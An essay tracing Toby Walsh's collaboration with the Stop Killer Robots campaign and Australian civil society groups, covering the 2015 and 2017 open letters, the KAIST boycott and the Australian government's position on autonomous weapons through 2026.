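# Toby Walsh, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and Australian civil society

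## How Walsh came to work with the campaign, 2012 to 2015

Toby Walsh is a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney. Since 2015 he has worked with Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. SafeGround, a small Australian disarmament organisation, coordinates the coalition's work in Australia, whose government has not backed such a treaty. Walsh's work with the coalition began with an open letter in July 2015 and a briefing at the United Nations that October. Disarmament campaigners and computer scientists had taken up the subject separately before then, for somewhat different reasons.

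### Autonomous weapons and human control

An autonomous weapon (a "killer robot" to campaigners and newspapers) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without a person choosing each one. UN texts use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, compares the autonomy involved to that of a chess program. People write the program and start it, but it soon reaches positions nobody has seen before and picks its own moves. Similarly, the weapon acts on what its camera registers after launch, which its operator could not have known beforehand (Russell 2022). It needs neither consciousness nor malice to do this. Remotely piloted drones fall outside the definition because a human pilot picks the target. Russell also sets aside antimissile systems, which fire on their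 own but target missiles.

The campaign's standard is "meaningful human control", which means a person must understand, limit and answer for each use of force. Mary Wareham, then the campaign's coordinator, tried to define the phrase in a podcast interview, SafeGround's *Mary Wareham on the Killer Robot Campaign* (2020). She said the operator has to understand the surroundings and the system, including what it might take for a target, and needs time to deliberate. The machine has to be predictable, pass relevant information back and allow the operator to intervene after activation. The mission needs limits on its area, its duration and the kinds of target the weapon may attack. Wareham said it is up to treaty negotiators to decide how much of each is enough, so an engineer cannot yet use the standard to determine which weapons are lawful.

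The campaign treats requiring meaningful human control and banning weapons without it as a single demand. Human Rights Watch (2018), speaking for the campaign, told diplomats that a rule requiring truly meaningful control already rules out every weapon that lacks it. By May 2025 the campaign's wording was more detailed. Stop Killer Robots' *Ethical Considerations Statement to UNGA informal consultations on LAWS* (2025) called for a treaty that would ensure meaningful human control over all weapons systems, ban those that people cannot properly control, and ban any that target people.

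Where governments negotiate such a treaty matters almost as much as what goes into it. Since 2014 they have discussed autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The CCW has 128 member states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *The story so far*, and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The UN General Assembly in New York and its First Committee, which handles disarmament, decide by vote. Russell cites as a precedent the nuclear test ban treaty, which the Assembly adopted in 1996 after it had stalled in a consensus body.

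A treaty adopted by majority vote binds only the states that join it, so the main weapon-makers can ignore it. Wareham was not especially keen on the Assembly. She pointed out that civil society gets less access there and that hostile states can spoil a text and then refuse to sign it. She also credited the CCW with one success, a 1995 ban on blinding lasers that came before armies had adopted them.

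### The campaign and its coordinator

In October 2012 a small group of non-governmental organisations met in New York and agreed to set up the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, as Wareham recalled in a statement to the First Committee on the campaign's behalf (2015). The campaign launched publicly in London in April 2013. IBTimes UK's *Global Campaign To Stop Killer Robots Launched In London* describes a "friendly" robot giving orders to passers-by in Parliament Square, and a speech by Jody Williams, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for her campaign against landmines.

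Wareham, a New Zealander at Human Rights Watch, coordinated the coalition from its start until March 2021. She had spent most of her career on two earlier treaties. According to her Human Rights Watch profile, *Mary Wareham*, she helped Williams coordinate the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1996 and 1997, then set up Landmine Monitor, a research project that checks whether governments keep to the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. At Oxfam New Zealand she worked towards the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions.

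Much of the new campaign's method came from the work on the two earlier treaties. Wareham kept a public record of what each government had said and done about autonomous weapons, so that citizens could confront their ministers with it. She drew on the way campaigners and friendly states had made both treaties outside the usual UN channels. In the SafeGround interview she said that such a process, once launched, should finish within 18 months, because committed officials move on and the text gets worse. She also thought a clear treaty with committed members mattered more than the number of members, though she wanted the United States, Russia and China to join.

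Landmines had killed or maimed hundreds of thousands of people before governments banned them. For Wareham, a main attraction of the new cause was the chance to act before there were casualties. But this meant the campaign had to base its case on a forecast, which campaigners were not well placed to make. In 2015, Russell found that Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel laureates were still saying such weapons could be 20 to 30 years away, while his colleagues in robotics said 18 months at most.

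Human Rights Watch had looked for scientists early. In February 2013 it emailed Russell, already a member of its Northern California committee, to ask for his support. The email raised the possibility of a robot shooting children playing with toy guns. Russell, puzzled at first, suggested starting with a professional code of conduct for computer scientists.

In a 2019 New York Times interview, republished by the NZ Herald, Walsh said he came to the subject gradually from about 2013. He had been reading about robotic weapons and noticed that most of his colleagues either didn't think about them or thought they were far in the future. Meanwhile, remotely controlled drones were flying over Afghanistan, and he thought removing the human operator would be a small technical step. In 2015 he organised a debate on the subject at a scientific conference. Soon afterwards Max Tegmark, a physicist at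 MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, asked him to help circulate a letter.

### The open letter of July 2015

The letter grew out of Russell's disappointing trip to Geneva in April 2015, when he addressed the CCW's second meeting on autonomous weapons as an invited expert. He told the delegates that AI researchers had begun to see these weapons as a threat to their field's reputation (Human Rights Watch, 2015). Afterwards he was popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela but unpopular with the Americans and the British. Treaty supporters in the AI community concluded that presentations would not be enough.

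GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015) credits Russell with the idea for the letter and the Future of Life Institute with organising it. Walsh helped draft it. According to Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015), Walsh and Russell announced the letter at a press conference during the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires. It came out on 28 July. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots did not organise the letter but welcomed it the same day in *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015). Walsh told Communications of the ACM (2015) that the letter was meant to help move the UN talks along.

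The text, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) reproduced in full, is barely a page long. It mentions the familiar dispute over whether robots would save soldiers' lives or make war easier to start, and then leaves it alone. Its case is about an arms race, and runs roughly like this:

1. AI has advanced so far that autonomous weapons are feasible "within years, not decades".
2. If any major military power pushes ahead with them, a global arms race is virtually inevitable.
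3. Unlike nuclear weapons, they need no costly or rare materials, so every significant military power will be able to mass-produce them cheaply. They become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".
4. Cheap, plentiful weapons reach the black market, and from there terrorists, dictators and warlords.
5. These weapons suit such buyers well, since they are ideal for assassination, for subduing a population or for killing the members of one ethnic group.
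6. An arms race would therefore harm humanity, and AI can protect people on battlefields without new tools for killing them.

The signatories also had a professional motive. Most chemists and biologists never wanted to build chemical or biological weapons and supported the treaties against them. The signatories wrote that AI researchers likewise did not want others to tarnish their field by building AI weapons and provoke a backlash against it.

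Russell intended that the letter's argument not rely on robots having poor aim. He had come to see the early emphasis on accidental killings, including those involving toy guns, as a strategic mistake. He also doubted that moral appeals would persuade governments that distrust each other's morals, so he wanted to appeal to national self-interest. His own version of the argument goes further than the letter. He argues that because each weapon doesn't need its own human supervisor, one person could launch a million of them, which makes small antipersonnel drones weapons of mass destruction.

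The signatories asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". This would presumably still allow defensive systems, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles, and any weapon over which a person keeps enough control. The letter defines neither "offensive" nor "meaningful human control", so some cases would be hard to classify, such as an automatic gun guarding a disputed border. The scientists took the phrase "meaningful human control" from the campaign but asked for a narrower ban. *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots*, an essay in The Conversation critical of the letter, noted that the campaign's own position had no exception for defensive weapons.

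The signature counts vary a lot between reports, mostly because people kept signing. Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* gives about 1,500 researchers at the release. A day later Tegmark reported over 1,700 researchers and over 11,000 other people. The campaign counted 3,037 researchers and more than 17,000 others on 15 January 2016, and in 2022 Russell gave 4,667 researchers and nearly 27,000 others. In the 2019 interview, Walsh recalled more than 5,000 signatures by the end of the conference, which matches neither the number of researchers nor the total. He also remembered the letter as covering all autonomous weapons, but it covered only offensive ones.

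### The exchange with Evan Ackerman

Within days Evan Ackerman, an editor at the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, published "We Should Not Ban 'Killer Robots,' and Here's Why". Gizmodo's "Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat" and Vice's "Or Maybe We Shouldn't Ban Killer Robots" both quote it at length. Ackerman thought a ban would be futile because companies want quadcopters that fly longer and carry more, for deliveries among other things, and that research is also weapons research. He argued that since armed robots will exist anyway, the sensible course is to make them ethical. A robot could check whether a person has a weapon, is pointing it or has fired it, and might in time do so better than a frightened soldier. If so, he argued, there may be a duty to build it, just as a self-driving car that is 5 per cent safer than its owner is worth having. Ackerman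 answered the worry that robots make it easier to use force by saying that this has been true of every weapon since the first thrown rock, and that the blame belongs to people rather than technology.

Russell, Tegmark and Walsh replied in the same magazine with "Why We Really Should Ban Autonomous Weapons". It had appeared by 5 August, the date of a Georgia Tech (2015) notice that links to it. The notice presents an article by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who called an outright ban premature because such weapons might reduce civilian casualties. Walsh and Russell have since returned to these objections several times, and their later work gives a fair idea of which ones they can answer.

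Walsh answers the charge of futility by arguing that a treaty does not have to stop the technology. In *Taking a stand against 'killer robots'*, Walsh (2016) gives the example of lasers, which hospitals use on eyes every day, though no arms company will sell an army one designed to blind. He adds that almost no weapons ban comes with inspectors, and that the world is better for these bans even though states sometimes break them. This answers Ackerman's point about commercial drones, since nobody proposed to ban those. It is a much weaker answer to the problem of a militant group that puts explosives and off-the-shelf software on a hobby quadcopter. The low cost that makes the weapons so dangerous, which is the third step in the letter's argument, also makes them hard to keep from anyone determined to have them. A treaty could plausibly prevent mass production by states and arms companies,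 which is a good part, but not all, of the danger described in the letter.

Walsh and Russell give different answers to the claim that robots could fight more ethically. Walsh said in 2019 that nobody knows how to program anything as subtle as international humanitarian law. That may have been true, but the argument gets weaker as AI improves. Russell's answer holds up better. He points out that the promise of fewer civilian deaths assumes armies will use autonomous weapons much as they now use drones. If more parties use these weapons, more often and against other kinds of target, civilian deaths could rise even though each weapon is more accurate.

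Ackerman's example of the thrown rock is harder to assess. Every long-range weapon has made attacking easier, but somebody still has to pick the targets for a cruise missile, and Russell argues that autonomous weapons remove this limit on scale. The Gizmodo writer, who had signed the letter, replied instead that Ackerman had overlooked the words "beyond meaningful human control". This defence seems unconvincing to me.

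When a robot applies the rules of engagement by itself, no person chooses each target, so Ackerman was defending the kind of weapon the letter would ban.

Another critic of the letter, the military robots researcher Jai Galliott, had supported the campaign in its early days and then changed his mind. Galliott (2015) called the letter misguided and perhaps reckless in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them*. Walsh replied in The Conversation with *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*, in which he welcomed the argument but disagreed "profoundly".

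Walsh and Russell worked with their opponents as well as arguing with them. They wrote a 2019 paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems: A Roadmapping Exercise*, with Arkin and four others (cited in Devitt 2021, *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*). Late that year Russell also joined a meeting of advocates and opponents at Tegmark's house in Boston. The group considered a compromise that would set a minimum size and explosive payload for autonomous weapons. This would rule out swarms of small antipersonnel drones but let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines and aircraft. Russell thought this was better than nothing, but worried that it would concede that machines may decide whom to kill.

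### New York, October 2015

Walsh's first documented event with the campaign took place on 20 October 2015 at UN headquarters, during the First Committee's annual session. UNSW, which called him an "accidental activist", said the campaign had invited him and noted that Australia had yet to take a formal stance. The revised flyer, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Addressing Concerns Over Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015), lists Costa Rica's ambassador, Juan Carlos Mendoza García, as opening the event and Miriam Struyk of the Dutch peace organisation PAX as moderator. The listed speakers are Walsh (still marked as unconfirmed), Wareham, Ian Kerr of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and Richard Moyes of the British group Article 36. An earlier programme, in Robohub's *Fully autonomous weapons* (2015), listed Wareham as moderator and Jody Williams among the speakers. A written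 statement by Williams is dated 20 October.

The campaign also held a media briefing. Walsh spoke to reporters at the UN that Tuesday, and AzVision's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots warns UN of threat* (2015) reports that he told them the Terminator was perhaps 50 years away and was not the worry. The speakers were worried about cheap drones and "stupid AI" that behaves unpredictably in the real world.

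The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) billed Walsh as a "special guest" in a press release. The nine organisations on its steering committee worked mostly on human rights, disarmament and peace. The robot arms control committee and the Pugwash Conferences included scientists, but those scientists had joined organisations that existed to control weapons. Walsh came from the field that would supply the technology, and some 3,000 of its researchers had signed the letter. He could tell diplomats that the weapons were close without sounding like a campaigner. He later recalled a senior UN official telling him that scientists rarely speak with one voice, and that the UN listens when they do.

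Walsh took the same case to Geneva, where he was due to speak on 14 April 2016, during the CCW's third round of expert talks. His article published that day links to the campaign's flyer for a side event on the same date. In the article he also called his own government's part in the talks until then disappointing.

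## The open letters of 2017 and the government's answer

In August 2017 Walsh released another open letter, this one signed by founders of AI and robotics companies. He published it in Melbourne at the opening of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. He sat on the conference's committee and had released an open letter at its 2015 meeting. The new letter had 116 signatories from companies in 26 countries, including Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google's DeepMind, according to UNSW's press release in the Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017). Walsh had collected the signatures, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Company founders demand UN action on killer robots*, which gives a total of 126 by 25 August. UNSW's count had reached 137 by November.

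### Why founders, and why August

The founders wrote in the letter that they felt "especially responsible" because others could turn the technology they were building into weapons (Future of Life Institute, *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, 2017). Governments had already heard from thousands of researchers, and Walsh hoped that support from industry would add urgency. Until then only one company, Canada's Clearpath Robotics, had formally called for a ban, and its co-founder Ryan Gariepy was the first to sign. The founders' support also helped counter Evan Ackerman's argument that a ban could not survive companies' desire for better drones, since the founders themselves stood to profit from better robots.

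The letter was weaker than its publicity suggested. According to the press release, the founders urged the UN to ban autonomous weapons, but the letter contains no such request. Instead, the founders implored governments to prevent an arms race and "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". Morris (2017) noted the difference in Fortune, calling the letter "more circumspect" than the release. The founders offered the UN their engineers' advice but promised nothing about what their own companies would build or sell. Some of the best-known signatories were also mainly academics, such as Russell, who signed as a founder of Bayesian Logic.

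Walsh had timed the release to the first meeting of the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons, due to start in Geneva on 21 August, the day the conference opened. But the UN cancelled the meeting because a few states had not paid their contributions. In the letter, the founders expressed regret at the cancellation and asked governments to double their efforts at the rescheduled meeting in November. On 30 August Wareham drew diplomats' attention to the letter at an informal event held by Germany, according to Human Rights Watch (2017). The campaign wanted the experts to move on to negotiating a ban by the end of 2018.

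### The letter to Malcolm Turnbull

The delay gave Walsh time to appeal to his own government before the experts met. He organised *An International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2017), a letter dated 2 November from 122 AI and robotics researchers to Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull. Most of the signatories taught at Australian universities, and about a dozen were deans or heads of schools. Several worked at Data61, a government research body that the letter praises in its first paragraph.

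The researchers thanked Turnbull for investing in AI and asked Australia to announce at the CCW that it supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which would make it the 20th country to do so. They also asked it to work with other states to conclude a new international agreement. They argued that weapons without meaningful human control over targets and lethal force "sit on the wrong side of a clear moral line".

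The researchers also appealed to Australia's international reputation. They said the country could now reclaim the moral leadership it had shown on nuclear non-proliferation. They pointed to its recent election to the UN Human Rights Council, where the special rapporteur Christof Heyns had raised the subject of autonomous weapons in 2013, though the seat gave Australia no particular power over a weapons treaty.

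The letter is closer to the campaign's position than the 2015 letter was. The Australians dropped the word "offensive", did not mention an arms race and relied largely on moral arguments, which Russell had doubted would move governments. The letter's title is broader than its requests. Walsh told Fairfax Media, in a report carried by The Armidale Express, that smart machines had plenty of beneficial military uses, including surveillance and mine clearing.

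Ian Kerr, a law professor at the University of Ottawa whom the campaign had listed alongside Walsh for its 2015 event in New York, coordinated a parallel letter to Prime Minister Justin Trudeau. *Call for an International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence* (Kerr, Bengio and colleagues, 2017) used nearly the same wording but appealed to Canada's part in the landmine treaty, arguably a better precedent than Australia's because Canada had started that treaty process. The Independent's *'Killer robots' that can decide whether people live or die* gives 216 Canadian signatories at the release, though it also attributes some of Kerr's remarks to Walsh. The number of signatories later passed 650. Each group asked its own country to become the 20th to back a ban. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018) shows that the campaign's list had grown to 26 countries by April 2018 but included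 neither Australia nor Canada.

### Incompetent machines and capable ones

Walsh made the strategic case in an article for The Conversation, published at the same time as the letter. He asked readers to imagine a Predator drone with a computer in place of its human pilot, deciding when to fire a missile. His immediate worry was still "stupid AI", since current machines could not make such decisions correctly. He expected machines to become capable in the longer term, and feared they would then destabilise world politics and become weapons of mass destruction, since one programmer could control a whole army.

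Incompetence and destabilisation are quite different worries. Incompetence is a problem with individual attacks, such as when a machine kills a farmer it has mistaken for a fighter. This problem should shrink as the software improves, and in the meantime an army could hold back any weapon that fails its tests. Destabilisation, by contrast, gets worse as the software improves. It depends on how many weapons there are and who owns them, so an accurate drone that anybody can buy in bulk may be more dangerous than an inaccurate one.

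In principle, one ban on weapons without meaningful human control would address both worries. If a person has to judge each attack, the machine's poor judgement matters less, and nobody can launch a million drones alone. But addressing each worry requires a different level of compliance. An army that gives up error-prone machines spares the civilians those machines would have killed, whatever other armies do. The balance of power would stay stable only if the strongest military states joined, and they have the most to lose by giving up a weapon that works.

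In Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over 'killer robot' fears* (2018), Walsh conceded that programmers might one day make a computer behave ethically, but said that any program can be hacked and that bad actors would remove the safeguards.

### Julie Bishop's reply

The Prime Minister's Office did not respond to Fairfax's request for comment. In July the government had announced A$50 million for a seven-year research project on military uses of AI. The foreign minister, Julie Bishop, answered the letter, and Walsh summarises her reply on his web page *Open Letter to PM of Australia*. According to his summary, the government considered it premature to support a pre-emptive ban but would remain actively engaged in the CCW and its expert group. It also committed to Article 36 reviews and to ensuring that there would always be "human interaction" with autonomous weapons.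 Walsh put "human interaction" in quotation marks, so the phrase is presumably Bishop's.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. An Article 36 review is a reasonable response to machines that cannot tell civilians from soldiers, since they ought to fail it. It does little to prevent destabilisation, because each state reviews its own weapons, and a cheap, accurate drone could pass every review and still upset the balance of power once dozens of armies had it.

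"Human interaction" is also a much weaker commitment than meaningful human control. Somebody interacts with every weapon, even if only to switch it on. Suppose an officer launches a drone over a city with instructions to kill anyone carrying a rifle. The officer has interacted with it, but does not know whom it will attack, cannot deliberate over each target and may be unable to call it back. The drone would fail most of the tests in Wareham's definition of control.

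The wording may have come from the UN talks. "Human-machine interaction" was on the agenda when the experts met in April 2018. In 2019 they adopted a principle that such interaction should ensure that autonomous weapons comply with international humanitarian law, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2023). The campaign also used the term when it asked governments to identify the "touchpoints" of interaction through which people could exercise control. The dispute in Geneva was over how much interaction to require and of what kind, which Bishop's commitment, at least as Walsh summarised it, did not specify.

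Walsh disagreed that a ban was premature. In the 2019 interview that the NZ Herald republished, he said the best time to ban a weapon is before it is available, because a ban is much harder once armies accept it as part of their tool kit. His favourite precedent, the ban on blinding lasers, supports this only in part, because China and the United States had developed such lasers before the ban, as Walsh wrote in The Conversation in 2015.

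In April 2018 the chair of the CCW's experts was still describing four different approaches to defining an autonomous weapon, which gives some support to Australia's view that a ban was premature. Wareham argued that negotiating was the best way for governments to resolve their differences over meaningful human control. She had a point, because governments have no reason to settle on a definition in talks without a mandate to negotiate. Australia also set no condition or date for when a ban would stop being premature, at least in Walsh's summary, and Human Rights Watch (2024) found it still using the word years later.

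### Could anyone verify a ban?

Malcolm Davis, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a Canberra think tank, opposed a ban at any time. In August he had argued in response to the founders' letter, in SBS News' *Open letter calls UN to ban 'killer robots'*, that there was no effective way to verify a ban. He said Russia, China and North Korea would not sign, and Australia would be at a severe disadvantage if it gave up weapons its adversaries had. In SBS News' *Global tech leaders call on UN to ban 'killer robots'*, he added that China and Russia could develop the weapons and refuse to admit inspectors, and that groups such as Islamic State would never agree to a ban.

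In *Regulating the Third Revolution in Warfare*, Walsh answered this kind of objection by pointing to chemical weapons, which are also cheap and easy to produce but which governments have banned. He added that countries do not keep chemical weapons to deter those who break the ban, because they have other military, economic and diplomatic deterrents. In his 2015 reply to Jai Galliott, he had also argued that stigma limits the use of chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions, even though some states break those bans or never joined them.

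The comparison with chemical weapons is weak on verification. Inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty can look for particular chemicals and the plants that make them, but it is much less clear what they would look for in an autonomous weapon. One of Walsh's own examples in 2015 was the SGR-A1, a sentry gun on the border between the Koreas that has an automatic mode. The difference between a permitted gun and a prohibited one could be a software setting, which the owner could change after the inspector leaves. Davis seems to be right that verification would be poor.

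Walsh's examples suggest that stigma can work without good verification. But stigma would be less reliable in a war between major powers if autonomous weapons proved as decisive as Walsh expects, so his warnings about their power weaken his comparison with chemical weapons. Russell, who had signed the founders' letter, told SBS that he was "not at all confident" the UN would act on it and was not sure the chance of a treaty was even 50 per cent.

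In April 2018, China's delegation told the campaign that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing or producing them. This position fitted neither man's account very well. Davis had expected China to reject any ban, but the ban China proposed would let a country legally build up an arsenal, and its adversaries could rely only on its promise not to use it.

### The KAIST boycott

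In 2018 Walsh put pressure on KAIST, South Korea's leading research university, which had opened a centre for defence and AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems on 20 February. The Korea Times reported that the centre was joining a global competition to develop autonomous arms, and mentioned armed quadcopters and AI-equipped unmanned submarines. According to a later report in The Korea Times (2018), KAIST's own list was more modest. It had four projects that could form part of an autonomous weapon but did not have to: a command system, navigation for an unmanned submarine, an aviation training system and object tracking.

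In *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project*, Hsu quotes Russell's account of what followed. Walsh, "in his individual capacity", and the campaign both wrote to KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, and as far as Russell knew, neither got a reply. After two weeks, Walsh proposed a boycott and asked other researchers to sign a letter. More than 50 researchers from 30 countries signed, including Russell, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

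The *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018) demanded an assurance from Shin that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. Its signatories said they would not visit KAIST, host its researchers or contribute to its research projects until he gave that assurance. They did not ask KAIST to close the centre or end its contract with Hanwha.

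Shin denied any intention to develop such weapons as soon as Times Higher Education asked about the letter, which was due for release on 4 April. He also promised that KAIST would do no research on "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control", the researchers' own phrase. Walsh at first said this left some questions unanswered. *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) reported that the 56 signatories called off the boycott on 9 April.

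Walsh, in *It's not too late to save the world from killer robots*, called this "an overnight success" and a precedent. The researchers quickly got the public promise they had asked for. It is harder to tell whether they changed what KAIST was doing, because Shin maintained that it had never planned to build such weapons, and the centre stayed open. The researchers also had no way to check the promise. Russell said it was the best they could hope for short of KAIST repudiating the contract, and that many signatories wanted to keep an eye on KAIST's work. The tactic probably works better against universities than against armies or arms companies, which depend less on academic visits and joint papers.

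The campaign pursued KAIST separately. On 5 March Wareham had written to South Korea's foreign minister, with a copy to Shin, to ask about the centre's purpose and to urge national legislation against fully autonomous weapons. The letter (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2018) contains no threat of a boycott, and Wareham credits the boycott to "artificial intelligence experts" in her report on the April meeting. Human Rights Watch, a member of the campaign, still told delegates about the boycott and KAIST's response when the experts' meeting opened in Geneva on 9 April.

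## Australian groups and the dispute with the government, 2019 to 2026

Walsh's appeals in 2017 and 2018 relied on researchers and company founders to sign letters. The slower work of lobbying Australian politicians fell mainly to SafeGround, which joined Stop Killer Robots in January 2019, according to Matilda Byrne's *Taking Action to Stop Killer Robots* (2024). SafeGround was already working on weapons left over from past wars in the Asia-Pacific. Byrne, then SafeGround's secretary, was speaking as the campaign's national coordinator by April 2019. She has since taught international relations at RMIT University in Melbourne.

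### SafeGround and its allies

Besides SafeGround, the campaign's Australian members in 2025 included Digital Rights Watch, the Independent and Peaceful Australia Network, the Medical Association for Prevention of War, Pax Christi Australia and two Quaker meetings, in Canberra and Victoria. The list comes from SafeGround's *Australia and Autonomous Weapons* (2025), a primer for policymakers. None of these groups is an organisation of engineers or AI researchers, so they need people like Walsh for technical questions.

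In September 2020, Byrne said that autonomous weapons got very little attention in Parliament, and that this left the Department of Defence to decide the matter in private. She was speaking in *Matilda Byrne on Australia's position on Killer Robots*, an episode of SafeGround's podcast *Stay in Command*, hosted by John Rodsted. Most of SafeGround's work in Australia has been aimed at changing this. Its August 2020 report, *Australia Out of the Loop*, urged the government to join the states calling for a ban. SafeGround also asks people to write to their local MP. Byrne also wanted universities to adopt policies against letting their research contribute to these weapons.

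SafeGround also promotes the campaign's parliamentary pledge, which any member of a national, state or regional parliament can sign. Signatories promise to support their governments in negotiating new law that "rejects the automation of killing". This wording is a little awkward for Australian MPs because their government does not want to negotiate such a law.

A few MPs took up the subject in 2021. In August Josh Wilson questioned Defence, which replied that a ban or any new legal framework was premature because of a "lack of consensus and understanding of the technology". In November Maria Vamvakinou told Parliament that Australia should support a binding treaty. SafeGround publicised both efforts in *Australia's Position on Autonomous Weapons Inadequate; Time for Clearer Policy* (McNabb, 2021), though it is unclear whether the group prompted either. In another speech that year, Andrew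 Leigh accused the government of a "somewhat opaque approach".

All three were Labor members, and Labor was then in opposition. It won the election in May 2022, but the policy barely changed. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Australia is Lagging in its Approach to Autonomous Weapons*, Byrne quoted the new government in July 2023 as saying that it "remains to be convinced new international law is required". But she thought Australia's diplomats had become more constructive. They now supported measures on the design and use of autonomous weapons, as long as nobody treated them as legal requirements.

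### Walsh and the campaigners

The clearest case of Walsh working with the Australian campaigners is a lunchtime panel at his university, UNSW, on 17 April 2019. UNSW's *Is now the time to ban lethal autonomous weapons systems?* (2019) lists him as the host. The other speakers were Byrne and Jessica Whyte, a political theorist who was studying how ideas about collateral damage have changed. They discussed the international movement for a ban and how it related to Australia, and UNSW later published a recording.

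There is little on the public record after that. In the 2020 podcast, Byrne cited Walsh's estimate that it would take about four weeks to build a crude autonomous weapon from existing technology. But there seems to be no later joint letter or joint evidence to Parliament, and no public record of either of them meeting a minister after Julie Bishop replied to the 2017 letter. They may have had private contacts.

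Walsh gave written evidence to a British parliamentary inquiry into AI in weapon systems (Walsh, in *Written Evidence (AIW0026)*). When an Australian parliamentary committee examined the same subject in 2024, its chapter on autonomous weapons cited neither Walsh nor SafeGround. The witnesses it cited came from Defence, think tanks, a university research group and the Australian Human Rights Commission.

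In February 2026 Walsh and Byrne both publicly criticised the government, apparently without coordinating. Byrne's article on military AI, published on 3 February, does not mention Walsh. On 25 February Walsh warned at the National Press Club in Canberra about the harms of unregulated AI in general (Burgess 2026, *Australia at risk of 'supercharged' harm from unregulated AI, Toby Walsh warns*). The same day, Mizen (2026) reported in the Australian Financial Review that Walsh wanted the AI company Anthropic to resist the Trump administration's demands for military use of its technology. Walsh also called for global rules on AI in warfare.

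### The government's case for existing law

The Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues* quotes at length from Defence's submission to the 2024 inquiry. Defence argued that international law already regulates how states develop, acquire and use any new weapon, including an autonomous one. Its lawyers carry out an Article 36 review of each new or materially modified weapon before Defence buys it or uses it in operations. Defence will not deploy a weapon it cannot use lawfully.

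Defence also described a "system of controls", in which several layers of governance, policy and procedure apply to every technology it uses. On this view, the people who design, test and review a weapon, and the commander who decides where to send it, can provide human control without a person approving each shot. Defence added that autonomous weapons could reduce casualties and the risk to its own personnel.

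This helps to explain a remark by General Angus Campbell, then Chief of the Defence Force, that troubled Byrne. Campbell had said there was never one answer to where a human would be involved. Byrne took this as leaving open the possibility of no human control over targeting at all. Campbell could also have meant that control is spread over many stages, but Defence did not rule out Byrne's reading.

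The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Australia and Lethal Autonomous Weaponry* (2024), a submission to the same inquiry, criticised the Article 36 reviews because states need not publish the results and no mechanism exists to make a state carry out a review or check that it did so in good faith. This is a serious objection to relying on reviews alone, since outsiders cannot tell a strict review from a lenient one.

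The Commission's other main argument is more doubtful. The proportionality rule forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The Commission said that AI can arguably never comply, however far it advances, because it cannot understand the value of human life. But a commander may be able to weigh the harm against the advantage before launch, for example when attacking a warship far from any civilian vessel. The Commission's argument is much stronger against a weapon that searches for targets in a town for hours, because the facts can change after launch.

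The witnesses also disagreed about who would be responsible for an unlawful killing. Byrne had explained in her podcast interview that the law can hold commanders responsible for a crime they could foresee and did nothing to stop, but that nobody can foresee what an opaque AI system will do. Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, accepted that individual responsibility could be hard to establish, because criminal law usually requires intent and knowledge, but said the state that chose to use the weapon remains responsible. State responsibility solves only part of the problem, because a state can pay compensation but can't be imprisoned.

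The committee sided with Defence and Liivoja. It concluded that existing law, particularly Article 36, was adequate, and that state responsibility would cover cases where no individual was responsible. It did not explain why it found their evidence more persuasive.

Participants in the inquiry agreed more about practice than about law. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, whose analyst Malcolm Davis had opposed a ban in 2017, recommended keeping humans "in" or "on" the loop for lethal capabilities, where a person either approves each attack or supervises the machine and can step in. The Commission wanted an informed human in the loop. RAND Australia, another think tank, said almost everyone accepted that the decision to end a life should stay under meaningful human control. It also urged Defence to keep disregarding the argument that its legal and ethical commitments put it at a disadvantage.

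If human control over the selection and attack of targets is so widely accepted, the campaign could reasonably ask why the government will not commit to it. Byrne wrote in 2023 that the government had not confirmed it would ensure such control, even when asked explicitly. Defence had said only that the chain of command retains accountability.

### Spending without a stated limit

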